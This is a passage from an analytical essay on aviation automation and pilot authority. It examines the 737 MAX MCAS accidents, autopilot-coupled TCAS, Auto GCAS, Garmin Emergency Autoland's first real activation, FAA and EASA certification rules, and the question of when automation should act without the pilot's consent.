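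*Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators listed nine factors contributing to the disaster, with Boeing as the catalyst but the other factors also necessary. In Creedy's summary, these included poor maintenance, pilot errors, and shortcomings in design and certification.

Investigators disagreed more sharply about Ethiopian 302. The Ethiopian report named only MCAS as the probable cause, according to Flightradar24. The Centre for Aviation reported that it also found Boeing's training for pilots moving to the MAX inadequate, and that a message meant to show a disagreement between the two sensors did not appear. The NTSB and France's investigation agency, the BEA, objected that the report left out their comments, and published them separately. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* accepted that mistakes in design and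 certification had created the conditions for the crash, but reported that some people involved in the investigation thought pilot performance had played an even greater role.

The flight history partly supports that view. The crew tried repeatedly to engage the autopilot with the stick shaker active. They left the thrust high, cut off the motor before the aircraft was in trim, and later turned it back on, contrary to the FAA's instructions. They then trimmed only briefly. The captain had 8,122 flying hours, but only 103 on the MAX, and the first officer had 361 hours in total.

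Several of these choices can be explained. A pilot with a stall warning has a good reason to keep the thrust up. The faulty sensor had also stopped the flight management computer from sending valid commands to the automatic throttle, and the crew got no explicit alert about this. With the hand wheel apparently stuck and both pilots tiring, turning the motor back on was the only quick way left to move the stabiliser. It might have worked if the captain had held the trim switch.

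Both sides had some stake in the dispute, since Ethiopia owns the airline and the United States had approved the aircraft. But leaving out crew performance was a real loss, because an investigation of MCAS alone would offer little help to the next crew with a stabiliser out of trim.

AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* quotes Guzzetti, a former NTSB investigator, who had no doubt that MCAS played a major role and thought Boeing deserved the criticism it received.

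The previous Lion Air flight supports both readings. It shows that a crew could survive the fault without knowing about MCAS. But only one of the three crews survived, and even that crew needed several activations to work out what was happening. Better training might well have saved Ethiopian 302. However, the safety analysis depended on ordinary crews responding immediately and correctly, and none of the three did.

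### Whether asking first could have worked

Requiring pilots to approve every trim movement by the autopilot would be impractical. If it trimmed once every ten seconds during a half-hour descent, the pilots would have to answer 180 requests, and they would soon stop thinking about them. At Nagoya, it would have been more useful to show a single prompt when a pilot engaged the autopilots. The crew could then have confirmed or rejected go-around mode, which neither pilot wanted.

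Under management by consent, pilots would seldom have had to approve MCAS activation in normal service, because airliners seldom reach a high angle of attack. But a genuine request would have appeared near a stall, when the pilot had no time to read it. If the pilot didn't respond, the aircraft would have lacked the handling correction that Boeing added MCAS to provide.

With a faulty sensor, management by consent would have been much safer by default, since the stabiliser would have stayed where it was unless a pilot approved the movement. But a pilot could have read a request to trim nose-down carefully and still approved it. The same sensor was setting off the stall warning, and lowering the nose is the normal response to a stall, so the request would have seemed sensible.

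Boeing kept the automatic action but limited it. Boeing said that in the revised design, MCAS acts only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than a pilot can counteract with the column. A crew that diagnoses the problem late, or not at all, should therefore still be able to fly the aircraft.

The software could also have required consent only after its first activation. When the captain of Ethiopian 302 trimmed nose-up, he was in effect refusing, but the original software waited five seconds and trimmed nose-down again. If it had needed his approval to repeat the action, the stabiliser would have stayed at 2.3 units with the electric motor still on, and he could have kept trimming until the aircraft was back in balance.

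## Avoiding collisions and landing when the pilot does not act

At Nagoya and on the 737 MAX, automation moved the stabiliser and the crews could not undo the effect in time. In other emergencies, the greater danger is that nobody acts because the pilot is slow, mistaken or unconscious. Automatic systems can now steer away from other aircraft, pull up before hitting the ground, or bring the aircraft down after the cabin loses pressure or the pilot collapses. These systems are the strongest argument for management by exception, although the evidence is much better for some than for others.

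### Flying a collision advisory by hand

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and does not depend on air traffic control. When it predicts that another aircraft will come too close, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend, level off or hold vertical speed. If both aircraft have the system, their units coordinate the advisories so that, for example, one crew climbs while the other descends.

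Standard TCAS cannot maneuver the aircraft. IATA, the airlines' trade association, tells pilots to disengage the autopilot and follow TCAS advisories smoothly and promptly, even if they conflict with a controller's instruction. This leaves pilots little choice, but if they do nothing, the aircraft stays on its existing path.

TCAS advisories gained priority over controllers' instructions after a collision above Überlingen, Germany, killed 71 people in 2002. One crew followed its advisory to descend, while the other followed a controller's instruction to descend despite an advisory to climb. According to Airbus (2023), crews had not reacted consistently to alerts, and the International Civil Aviation Organization and national authorities then decided that TCAS should take precedence.

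Under the international standard, a pilot should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds and accelerate at a quarter of the force of gravity. From level flight, the aircraft then takes about three seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute, the rate that an ordinary climb or descend advisory requires.

Pilots often fall short of this. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, a report for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of Europe. They judged pilots' responses to 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, in two ways.

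| Response | 8 seconds after the advisory | 12 seconds after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, by the strict method | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| Correct, allowing for reaction time and acceleration | 55.0% | 53.7% |
| Right direction but too weak, by the second method | 31.4% | 28.4% |

The strict method compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the speed the advisory requires. This can be unfair at eight seconds, because a crew descending at 1,500 feet per minute who get an advisory to climb need about eleven seconds to reach the required rate, even if they respond exactly as the standard expects. The second method allows for this, but even then only a little over half of the responses were correct.

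Responses were less accurate when the advisory was to climb or descend, and no more than 33 percent were correct by either method. Advisories can also change during an encounter, for example from a climb to a descent if the other aircraft manoeuvres. Crews responded wrongly to more than half of the advisories that reversed direction or required a faster climb or descent.

The study's first edition probably overstated the share of crews that had manoeuvred in the opposite direction, which it put at 34 percent. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, publicised that figure. In the 2022 edition, Michalski and Drozdowski wrote that the strict method may overcount opposite responses, and their second method gave a figure of around 5 percent for climb and descend advisories.

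### Why pilots respond badly

Few pilots get much practice responding to advisories outside the simulator. The recordings contained 1,256 initial advisories in a little over nine million flight hours, about one every 7,000 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every nine years.

Pilots also sometimes disagree with the advice. EUROCONTROL and IATA surveyed 3,800 pilots from 95 countries and reported that crews did not follow 15 percent of advisories, most often because they could see the other aircraft. The radar study found a much larger share of faulty responses, perhaps because many pilots who responded too weakly believed they had complied. By the second method, 14 to 18 percent of responses were neither correct nor merely too weak, which is close to the survey's 15 percent.

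A pilot who sees the other aircraft may be right that there is no danger. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, more than half of European advisories come from two ordinary situations. In one, an aircraft climbs towards its assigned altitude while another cruises 1,000 feet above that altitude. The climbing crew intend to level off, but TCAS projects the climb onwards and predicts a possible collision.

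What a pilot sees out of the window is still a poor reason to ignore the advice, because the pilot can misjudge another aircraft's height or look at the wrong aircraft. The other crew may also already be manoeuvring on the assumption that both crews will comply. Michalski and Drozdowski found that correct responses increased the vertical distance between aircraft, but they had too few serious cases to measure how much danger the bad responses caused.

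### Letting the autopilot fly the advisory

Airbus's coupled version connects TCAS to the autopilot. Botargues explains in *Airbus AP-FD TCAS Mode* that if the autopilot is on, it flies the advisory. If the autopilot is off, the pilot flies by hand, following steering cues from the flight director. According to Airframer, Airbus certified the function on the A380 and planned to offer it for its other fly-by-wire aircraft.

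With the autopilot on, collision avoidance is management by exception. The advice is the same as before, but now the aircraft climbs or descends unless a pilot disconnects the autopilot. The crew monitor the manoeuvre and report it to the controller. When the advisory ends, the autopilot returns the aircraft to the altitude the pilots had selected.

The automatic response is not especially quick. SKYbrary's *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability* gives a delay of three to five seconds and an acceleration of 0.15 to 0.25 g. With the longest delay and the lowest acceleration, an aircraft in level flight would need about ten seconds to reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Link autopilot with ACAS (Airborne Collision Avoidance System)* (2011) reports that trials in Toulouse reduced the response delay to no more than four seconds, only one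 second less than the standard allows a pilot.

The benefit should therefore come mainly from consistency. A good pilot can match the autopilot, but nearly a third of the crews in the radar study responded in the right direction but too weakly. The autopilot should correct most of these cases. It is less clear that the autopilot would help when pilots disagree with the advisory, because they can disconnect it.

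Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that pilots fully complied in 68 percent of experimental runs. A training programme was effective, but a changed traffic display made no significant difference. Having the autopilot respond automatically increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with crossing climbs, in which the aircraft has to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Pilots who saw traffic above them may have taken over when the autopilot began to climb towards it. If so, the automation needs to show why a manoeuvre that looks dangerous is the safer one.

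Published service data do not show how often crews with the coupled version comply. Michalski and Drozdowski found no clear difference between Airbus and Boeing aircraft, but they grouped the aircraft by type rather than by whether they had the function. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* presents the function as a remedy for the more than 40 percent of advisories that crews do not follow correctly. The design makes that a reasonable expectation, but the effect has not yet been measured.

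Needless advisories matter more once the autopilot acts on them, because each one can take an aircraft away from its assigned altitude. Airbus therefore also offers a function that reduces the number of advisories. EUROCONTROL had proposed that the autopilot slow the aircraft's climb or descent sooner as it nears its target altitude, so that TCAS is less likely to predict a collision.

The coupled version also depends on the crew having TCAS switched on and in the right mode, because the autopilot can only follow an advisory if TCAS issues one. In a two-week sample of about 122,000 airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found that 1.4 percent had no working TCAS. In another 0.6 percent, TCAS was in a mode that shows nearby traffic but gives no resolution advisories. They believed this was usually because the crew had selected the wrong setting.

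### Pulling a fighter away from the ground

Military pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, concentrating on a target, or unconscious from the force of a tight turn. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the US Air Force estimated that such crashes accounted for 26 percent of F-16 losses but 75 percent of F-16 fatalities. The share of fatalities is probably so much higher because a pilot who does not see the ground coming has no reason to eject.

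The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control when the pilot does not act. It uses GPS to locate the aircraft and a digital map to examine the terrain around its present and projected positions. If the projected path meets the ground, the system waits until the last moment when it can still recover, then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The US Air Force Research Laboratory developed it with NASA and Lockheed Martin, the F-16's manufacturer. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes nearly three decades of research, with F-16 flight tests beginning in 2009.

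The system waits so long because fighter pilots often fly low or dive towards the ground on purpose. An early pull-up would spoil an attack or a training exercise, and after several, pilots would want to switch the system off.

Activating late keeps the automation from interfering with a pilot who recovers in time. Suppose a jet is diving at 30 degrees with its wings level, at 800 feet per second (about 470 knots). It descends 400 feet every second, and pulling out at five times the force of gravity uses about 650 feet. A pilot who wants one second in reserve has to start pulling up at about 1,050 feet. Automation that acts at 750 feet does not interfere with this pilot but still saves one who has not pulled up by then.

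A few tenths of a second is too little time for pilots to decide whether to veto the pull-up. But they lose little, because they had full control until then and could have pulled up themselves. According to Defence Blog, they can also override the system, which would be useful if, for example, a fault made it pull up far from the ground. The system does not need the pilot to do anything, so it can act even if the pilot is unconscious.

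In May 2016, a foreign pilot training in an F-16 lost consciousness during a manoeuvre. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* reports that Auto GCAS detected the imminent crash, took over and rolled the aircraft upright. In August, the pilot went to Edwards Air Force Base in California to meet the squadron that had tested the system. They met in an auditorium named after Major Aaron George, a test pilot who died with a photographer, Judson Brohmer, when their jet flew into the ground in 2001. The jet did not have Auto GCAS, and the squadron's commander told Air Force Reserve Command that the system could have saved them.

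AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The count is undated, but it is higher than Lockheed Martin's earlier count of nine F-16s and ten pilots. These figures are more convincing than most claims of prevented accidents because the system activates only at the last moment, when a pilot who has still not reacted probably would not recover without it. If it had acted ten seconds before impact, the pilot might well have recovered anyway.

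AFRL counts only successes, not needless pull-ups or equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway, so we cannot tell from its count how often the system fails or how much trouble it causes. AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths of this kind, which allows for some failures. Judging from the design, likely causes of failure include a wrong GPS position, an obstacle missing from the map, and an aircraft too badly damaged to complete the pull-up. A needless pull-up would usually just take the aircraft to a safer height, but it could be dangerous if another jet were flying close above.

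The system entered service on the F-35 in 2019. It would be harder to justify on an airliner. Airliners are slower to manoeuvre, so the automation would have to act earlier, when the crew might still be about to recover, and a hard pull-up could injure passengers. Airliners instead have terrain warnings like the one at Cali, which leave the manoeuvre to the pilots.

### Descending and landing without a pilot

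In October 1999, a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart flew on for nearly four hours after its pilots stopped answering the radio, then crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people on board. Investigators concluded that the cabin had lost pressure and the pilots had been incapacitated by lack of oxygen, but could not establish why the pilots had not received emergency oxygen. The Air Current, an aviation news publication, reports that this accident directly inspired Garmin's Emergency Autoland.

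Garmin makes electronics for business and private aircraft. Its Emergency Descent Mode starts an automatic descent when cabin pressure becomes abnormally low. The descent is meant to bring the aircraft to breathable air before the people on board lose consciousness, or to give them a chance to recover if they already have.

Emergency Autoland goes further and lands the aircraft. A pilot or passenger can start it by pressing a button. It can also start by itself if the pilot has not touched any controls for a certain time, or if Emergency Descent Mode has stayed active for a sustained period.

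With the inactivity trigger, a pilot's failure to respond is a reason for the automation to act, because it is evidence that the pilot needs help. Under management by consent, the automation would wait for the pilot's approval.

Once active, Autoland engages the autopilot and automatic throttle. It first holds the wings level, or climbs if high terrain is nearby, while it looks for an airport. It chooses one by comparing runway dimensions, wind and rain, then flies there and broadcasts its plan by radio. Near the runway it lowers the flaps and landing gear. After touchdown it brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines so rescuers can approach safely.

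A conscious crew should have some warning of a pressure problem before any of this happens. Bristol Groundschool's *Autoland in Practice* says that the Beechcraft King Air 200, a twin-engine turboprop, gives a warning when cabin altitude reaches about 10,000 feet. Cabin altitude is the height at which the outside air has the same pressure as the cabin air. Pilots can also cancel Autoland after it has started and fly the aircraft themselves, but they cannot cancel only some of its functions.

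### The first emergency landing, in Colorado

On 20 December 2025, two pilots were flying a King Air B200 with no passengers out of Aspen, Colorado, when it suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the pilots immediately put on their oxygen masks, and the emergency descent and Autoland systems engaged automatically (AIN, *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation*, 2025). Autoland chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and landed the aircraft there safely.

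Both pilots were conscious throughout. The operator said the pilots had decided to leave the system on while they monitored it, and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. The operator also gave the system's "binary (all-or-nothing) function" as a reason for leaving it engaged.

Meanwhile, Autoland's synthetic voice was reporting "pilot incapacitation" on the radio. One broadcast announced a landing in 19 minutes. Ryan Barstad, another pilot in the area, heard someone report the loss of pressure only a couple of times, apparently through an oxygen mask. The tower controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a working radio, cleared it to land on any runway, and closed the airport to other traffic.

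The pilots could talk only on the emergency frequency. Garmin had designed Autoland for passengers, with a touchscreen that let them speak to controllers without touching the flight controls. The company had given less thought to what a conscious pilot would want, such as a choice of radio frequency. This crew would have had to cancel the automatic landing to regain normal use of the radios.

The crew had chosen to let Autoland continue, but people on the ground could not easily tell that they were still conscious. The confusion did little harm in this case, but it made the emergency seem worse than it was and caused an airport to close.

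No later landing of this kind had come to light by the autumn of 2026. Garmin (2026) announced that more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, up from the 1,700 that FlightGlobal had reported after the Colorado landing. In *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, Daleo (2026) reported that, at the time of the announcement, the system still had only one recorded activation outside tests and demonstrations. Garmin had called the Colorado flight the first use "from start-to-finish" in a real emergency, so pilots may have cancelled other activations without attracting attention.

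One successful landing is weak evidence of reliability, since a system that fails half the time would have an even chance of succeeding on its first attempt. Garmin's test programme is better evidence. Garmin began test flights in 2014, achieved the first fully automatic landing in early 2016, and received certification in 2020 after many more flights and an analysis of possible failures. Crosswinds were particularly difficult because the corrections pilots make by feel are hard to program.

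### Conscious pilots and a system built for unconscious ones

Leaving Autoland engaged was defensible, but Garmin and the FAA had not approved the system for that situation. The King Air's flight manual supplement limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. The FAA told The Air Current that partially incapacitated pilots may also use it. The crew's operator relied on the pilot in command's authority to depart from the rules as far as an emergency requires.

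The limit exists because Garmin accepted less reliability than airliner landing systems must have. Automatic landing in very poor visibility requires two or three independent sets of some equipment and suitable guidance at the airport. Garmin thought these requirements would prevent many small aircraft from having the system. Phil Straub, who runs its aviation division, argued that an aircraft whose crew is incapacitated already has little chance of landing safely, so even a less reliable system is a great improvement.

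In the expected-loss comparison, this means that the expected loss from doing nothing is very high. Suppose, for illustration, that Autoland failed in one landing out of a hundred. A pilot who fell unconscious while flying alone would be far safer with it, because the aircraft would otherwise almost certainly crash, but two healthy pilots in good weather would be much safer landing the aircraft themselves.

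The Colorado crew were somewhere in between. They were conscious, but they were wearing masks, flying in ice over mountains, and dealing with a fault they did not understand. If a lack of oxygen had begun to affect them, their judgment would have been less reliable than Autoland, and they might not have noticed. Leaving Autoland engaged protected them from that risk, and they could still take over.

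How much the pilots' readiness to take over protected them depends on what they knew about Autoland's limits. Autoland cannot perform a go-around. If a vehicle had been on the runway, the pilots would have had to notice it, cancel the landing and fly the go-around themselves, close to the ground and with little time. The flight manual supplement does not mention this limitation, and its description of possible failures mostly covers the period before flight or accidental activation. The Air Current found no clear evidence that operators had developed formal training or standard procedures for monitoring Autoland.

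According to the same publication, if the landing had gone wrong, people would almost certainly have blamed the pilots, even if they had lacked the information they needed to supervise the system. That prediction seems fair, but blaming the pilots would have been a poor way to assign responsibility, because the design gave a monitoring crew so little information.

More pilots may make the same choice in future. When the light aircraft maker Cirrus introduced a parachute for the whole aircraft in 1998, it was controversial, and other pilots criticised some who used it when they might have been able to land. Its use is now normal, and Cirrus credits it with saving 270 lives. The parachute is not management by exception, because someone on board must activate it, but attitudes to Autoland could change in a similar way. Healthy pilots might then rely on a system whose safety case assumed that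 no healthy pilot was on board. Garmin told The Air Current that it would learn from activations and look for improvements.

### When acting first is justified

Systems that act without waiting for the pilot's approval are easiest to justify when they have a narrow task. An autopilot that flies a TCAS advisory changes only the aircraft's vertical speed, and Auto GCAS performs one kind of recovery, so engineers can test each across most of the conditions it will meet. Autoland has a much broader task, because it must choose an airport, find a route in changing weather, communicate and land. It is acceptable mainly because the alternative is much worse when the pilot is unconscious.

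A good trigger measures the danger itself. Auto GCAS comes close because it acts when the aircraft's predicted path meets the ground and the last chance to recover has arrived. It does not need to detect whether the pilot is unconscious or distracted. Autoland infers the pilot's condition from cabin pressure or inactivity, and in Colorado it treated two conscious pilots as incapacitated. MCAS also had a narrow task, but it relied on a single sensor that could falsely indicate danger.

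Some false alarms do more harm than others. TCAS produces many advisories in situations that would have resolved themselves, but following one usually means a moderate change of vertical speed for less than a minute. It is acceptable for an autopilot to follow these advisories as long as the manoeuvre does not create a new conflict. MCAS, however, could activate needlessly again and again until the aircraft became uncontrollable. Designers should therefore consider both how often an automatic system acts needlessly and what state it leaves the aircraft in each time.

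Automation may also have to act before asking the pilot because time is short, but this may be true for only part of an emergency. Auto GCAS has a second or less and TCAS has well under a minute, so neither can wait for a slow pilot. An emergency descent cannot wait long either, since a pilot without oxygen may soon be unable to answer. But in the Colorado case, at least 19 minutes passed between one of Autoland's broadcasts and the landing, which was plenty of time to ask the crew what they wanted.

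Garmin could keep Autoland's automatic start and, once the aircraft was safely under control, display a prompt asking whether a pilot was able to respond. If nobody answered, Autoland would continue. A pilot who answered could take back the radios, correct the broadcast about incapacitation, and choose between taking over and letting the system land. A pilot short of oxygen might answer with misplaced confidence, so it would be safer for the automatic landing to continue unless the pilot deliberately cancelled it.

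## What certification rules assume about the pilot's power to stop automation

The Colorado crew left Autoland engaged under a US rule that lets the pilot in command depart from other flight rules in an emergency. The rule, published in the online federal regulations (eCFR) as *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, makes that pilot "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and gives them "final authority" over it. A pilot who departs from the rules must explain why in writing if the FAA asks.

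International rules are similar. Under the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) rules of the air, the pilot in command is responsible whether or not they are handling the controls, and has final authority over the aircraft. *Safeguarding Pilot Authority*, from the European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots' associations, traces the captain's emergency powers to these ICAO rules and to Europe's own operating rules.

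The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) gave an airline captain full authority "without limitation", but over "other crewmembers and their duties", not automation. The captain has legal authority to order a first officer to stop a descent started too early, but needs a working control to stop one started by a computer. Certification rules, which a manufacturer must meet before an airline can fly the design, determine whether the aircraft has that control.

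### Disconnecting and overriding the autopilot

The US rule on airliner autopilots, the eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, requires each pilot to have a quick-disengage control for the autopilot on the control wheel and another for the automatic throttle on the thrust levers. Manufacturers must also assess what would happen if the autopilot failed to disengage on command. Europe has a matching rule with the same number.

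Under the certification rule, disengaging the autopilot in normal conditions may cause only a minor disturbance to the aircraft. In rare or abnormal conditions the disturbance may be larger, as long as recovery does not demand exceptional skill, alertness or strength. The China Airlines 747 crew off San Francisco needed this kind of protection, because their autopilot had been holding a large control input they did not know about.

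An earlier version of the rule, archived as the FAA's *Automatic pilot system*, required an autopilot that pilots could "quickly and positively" disengage. The A300 at Nagoya had a working disconnect control, but the first officer pushed the column instead. Under the current version, which dates from 2006, the autopilot "may not create a potential hazard" when the crew applies force to override it. An autopilot that kept trimming against the pilot, as at Nagoya, would be hard to reconcile with this wording.

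Designers can choose how to comply, for example by making the autopilot disconnect or stopping it from trimming. *SE032*, an industry safety measure on autoflight design, is more specific, calling for autopilots to yield to significant force on the controls and to alert the crew if the aircraft's response differs significantly from the autopilot's commands. At Nagoya, such an alert could have warned the crew that the autopilot was commanding a climb while they were trying to land.

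The FAA also wanted to prevent confusion about modes. FlightGlobal reported that the agency knew of no business jet crashes related to these systems, but had counted four incidents involving autopilot disconnection or improper pilot procedures that it thought could easily have been accidents. The agency expected the problem to worsen as the systems grew more complex. The rule therefore requires a display of the current mode and any change of mode. The position of a selector switch does not meet this requirement, presumably because it shows only the mode the pilot last selected.

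Under one paragraph of the rule, the autopilot may not produce hazardous loads or hazardous deviations from the flight path, even when it malfunctions, but the manufacturer may assume that the pilot begins to correct the problem "within a reasonable period of time". The rule does not define that period in seconds. A pilot may react almost at once to a sudden roll, but may not react to a slow drift off the flight path until something else draws attention to it.

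The autopilot rule would not have helped the MAX crews much. MCAS operated only when the autopilot was off, so pressing the quick-disengage button could not stop it.

### Designing for crew error

Section 25.1302 is broader and covers the equipment that pilots operate from their seats. When the FAA introduced the rule in *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), it said the aim was to reduce design-related errors and to let crew members detect and manage their own errors.

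The eCFR's *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* requires a manufacturer to show that qualified, trained pilots can safely perform all the tasks the equipment is intended for, considering each system both alone and in combination with others. The equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously, and its design must let the crew "intervene in a manner appropriate to the task". As far as practicable, it must also help the crew manage the errors that a manufacturer can reasonably expect in service. This last requirement does not cover poor hand-flying, malice, recklessness or actions under threat.

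The rule does not specify who must be able to predict what the equipment will do. The engineers who designed the system to delete altitude restrictions when the runway is changed could predict the deletion, and so could a pilot who remembered the relevant page of the manual. But most of the pilots whom Mauro and colleagues questioned could not explain why an aircraft had missed its altitude restrictions in a correctly programmed descent. Asking ordinary airline pilots to predict the system's next action would be a stricter test than checking that the manual describes that action.

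Approving a proposal without fully understanding it should count as an error that manufacturers can expect, since pilots in Olson and Sarter's study did it often. Under this reading, the design should include not only an approval button but also help for a pilot who has approved too much, such as a list of the deleted restrictions and a single key to restore them. A manufacturer could argue that such a feature would be too complicated, because the rule requires this help only "to the extent practicable".

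The phrase "appropriate to the task" does not clearly require an off switch for every automated action, so an aircraft can meet the rule and still have limits that the captain cannot override in normal operation. The certification rules therefore do not guarantee the captain all the controls needed to exercise the final authority that section 91.3 grants.

The FAA wrote its guidance on the rule, *AC 25.1302-1* (2013), to match that of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The guidance includes assumptions about what crews can do. So both regulators had recognised the subject of crew capability years before the MAX accidents, even though Boeing's safety analysis still relied on pilots responding immediately.

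### What changed after the 737 MAX

In December 2020 the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which directed the FAA to require manufacturers to consider realistic pilot response times when they assess how failures would affect a significantly changed airliner. This requirement addressed the weakness that the National Transportation Safety Board had identified in its report on MCAS.

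The pilot's response time matters because an error can grow while the pilot is working out what is happening. On Ethiopian 302, MCAS first moved the stabiliser by 2.5 units in nine seconds. At that rate, a pilot who stopped the movement after three seconds would have had to correct about 0.8 units. The captain began trimming back only after the full 2.5 units had built up. An analyst who assumed a three-second response would have assessed a much milder hazard than the one the crew faced.

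The act does not define what counts as realistic. A test pilot who knows a failure is coming will respond faster than a line pilot who is also dealing with a stall warning. An average response time would also be misleading, since half of all crews might be slower. It would be more cautious to time ordinary crews as they face all the alerts the failure causes, and to design for the slower crews.

In the summer of 2026, section 25.1329 still had its 2006 wording and section 25.1302 its 2013 wording. In late 2025, the FAA still listed as active its 2013 guidance on *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* and its 2014 guidance on autopilots, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2*.

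The FAA can change its practice in other ways. In 2024, for instance, it revised section 25.1309, the general rule on system failures, which manufacturers use to justify classifications like the one Boeing gave MCAS. But the autopilot rule itself still gives no number for "a reasonable period of time".

### Responsibility without control

Olson described the problem of being responsible without having enough authority. David Woods and colleagues, who study human error in complex systems, call this the "responsibility-authority double bind". A captain faces it when the aircraft blocks a manoeuvre and, in practice, also when an override is available but the captain cannot tell that it is needed.

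Pilots' organisations want to avoid the double bind by keeping authority with the pilot. In a joint position paper, ECA and IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, argued that humans should retain "full control and accountability in all operations" (ECA & IFALPA, 2025). African Pilot (2026) reported that the paper's principle is that accountability and authority must align, and that people held responsible need to understand the system as well as control it. Pilots' unions have an obvious interest in keeping pilots in charge, but Olson and Sarter's experiment showed that the point about understanding is sound.

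Defenders of hard limits reply that pilots who can exceed a limit will sometimes do so by mistake, and that the limits prevent more accidents than they cause. An A320 pilot who has to climb away from a mountain can pull the sidestick fully back, and the computers will normally keep the aircraft from stalling. Without the limit, a frightened pilot would have to judge how far to pull back without stalling.

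The claim is plausible but hard to prove by counting cases. If a limit prevents a stall, the crew may land without anyone investigating, but a limit that acts on false data can injure passengers or cause a crash. Accident records therefore tend to show the harm more clearly than the benefit. Auto GCAS has an unusually good record of lives saved, but pilots can override it, so it does not support the case for limits they cannot override.

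Even if the defenders are right about safety, the double bind remains. If a limit prevents ten accidents for each one it causes, passengers are clearly better off with it. But when it does cause an accident, the captain is still directly responsible under the law.

The fairer remedy may be to shift some of the responsibility to the manufacturer. If a manufacturer removes the pilot's ability to refuse an action, it should answer for cases where that action was wrong. Investigators can already assign part of the blame to a design, as they did after the MAX accidents. But section 91.3 makes no exception for an aircraft the captain could not control.

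### How Europe classes machine learning

Machine-learning software derives its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by engineers, which makes it harder for manufacturers to verify and for pilots to predict. EASA addressed both problems in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. The paper classifies systems by who decides, who acts and how far the user can intervene.

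The paper defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. By that definition, automation that works by exception has some authority, because it does not need the pilot's approval. The table compares the paper's levels with management by consent and management by exception.

| Level | What the system does | User's authority, according to the paper | Nearest arrangement |
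| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full | Neither, because the pilot decides |
| 1B | Helps the user choose between options | Full | Usually neither, because the pilot carries out the choice |
| 2A | Carries out the user's decision, or decides and acts under the user's direction | Full | Consent or exception |
| 2B | Makes and carries out some decisions fairly independently | Partial | Mostly exception |
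| 3A | Decides and acts, with the user stepping in after an alert | Limited | Exception, with less monitoring |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | Not applicable | Autonomous operation |

Level 2A includes both arrangements, so it doesn't match either one alone. One of the paper's examples is an assistant that configures the aircraft for landing after the pilot has decided on it, which is management by consent. Another is a system that decides whether to land or go around at decision height, the point by which a pilot must see enough of the runway to continue. The pilot can go around even if the system has decided to land, so this is management by exception.

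The paper describes the pilot's authority as full in both examples, even though their default outcomes are opposite. If decision height is 200 feet and the aircraft is descending at 700 feet per minute, the pilot has about 17 seconds before touchdown to notice a wrong decision to land and reverse it. The pilot has full formal authority, but their ability to prevent the landing depends on what they can see and do in that time.

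The boundary below Level 2A is also unclear. The paper describes Level 1B as support for a choice that the user then carries out, but a note allows some automatic action at Level 1. A manufacturer could therefore dispute which level applies to a system that acts after the user approves. Under the paper's guidance, a manufacturer in doubt should assume the higher level.

A system's level does not change in flight and reflects the most independent function it can perform. If a system needs approval for nine functions and performs a tenth without it, the tenth determines its level. This prevents a manufacturer from hiding one independent function among many that need approval, but a pilot could not tell from the level which functions will wait for approval.

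The paper's example of Level 2B is a virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew. It talks with the human pilot, shares tasks and can renegotiate who does what during the flight. The pilot can still intervene in every action but gives up some authority over decisions. This puts the pilot in a mild form of the double bind, because the user at Level 2 "consistently remains accountable for the operations".

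A reduced crew also leaves fewer people to approve or intervene. Research for the European agency examined a proposal to let one airline pilot rest during cruise while the other flew alone. It concluded in 2025 that, in today's cockpits, this could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as having two pilots on duty. If the pilot on duty became too ill to respond, requests for approval would go unanswered and automatic actions would go ahead unchecked until the other pilot woke up and understood the situation.

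Level 3A depends on alerts. In the paper's example, a person supervising a fleet of drones ends one drone's flight after an alert. This resembles the part of Sheridan's scale where the computer informs a person only when its own rules call for it. If the system does not detect its own mistake, it gives no alert, and the students in Skitka's study often missed events that their aid did not announce.

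Only systems with a machine-learning component receive a level. A program that learned from data to suggest radio frequencies would be at Level 1B. MCAS would have had no level because it was conventional software. Existing airliners still depend mainly on sections 25.1302 and 25.1329.

### Limits on what the agency will accept

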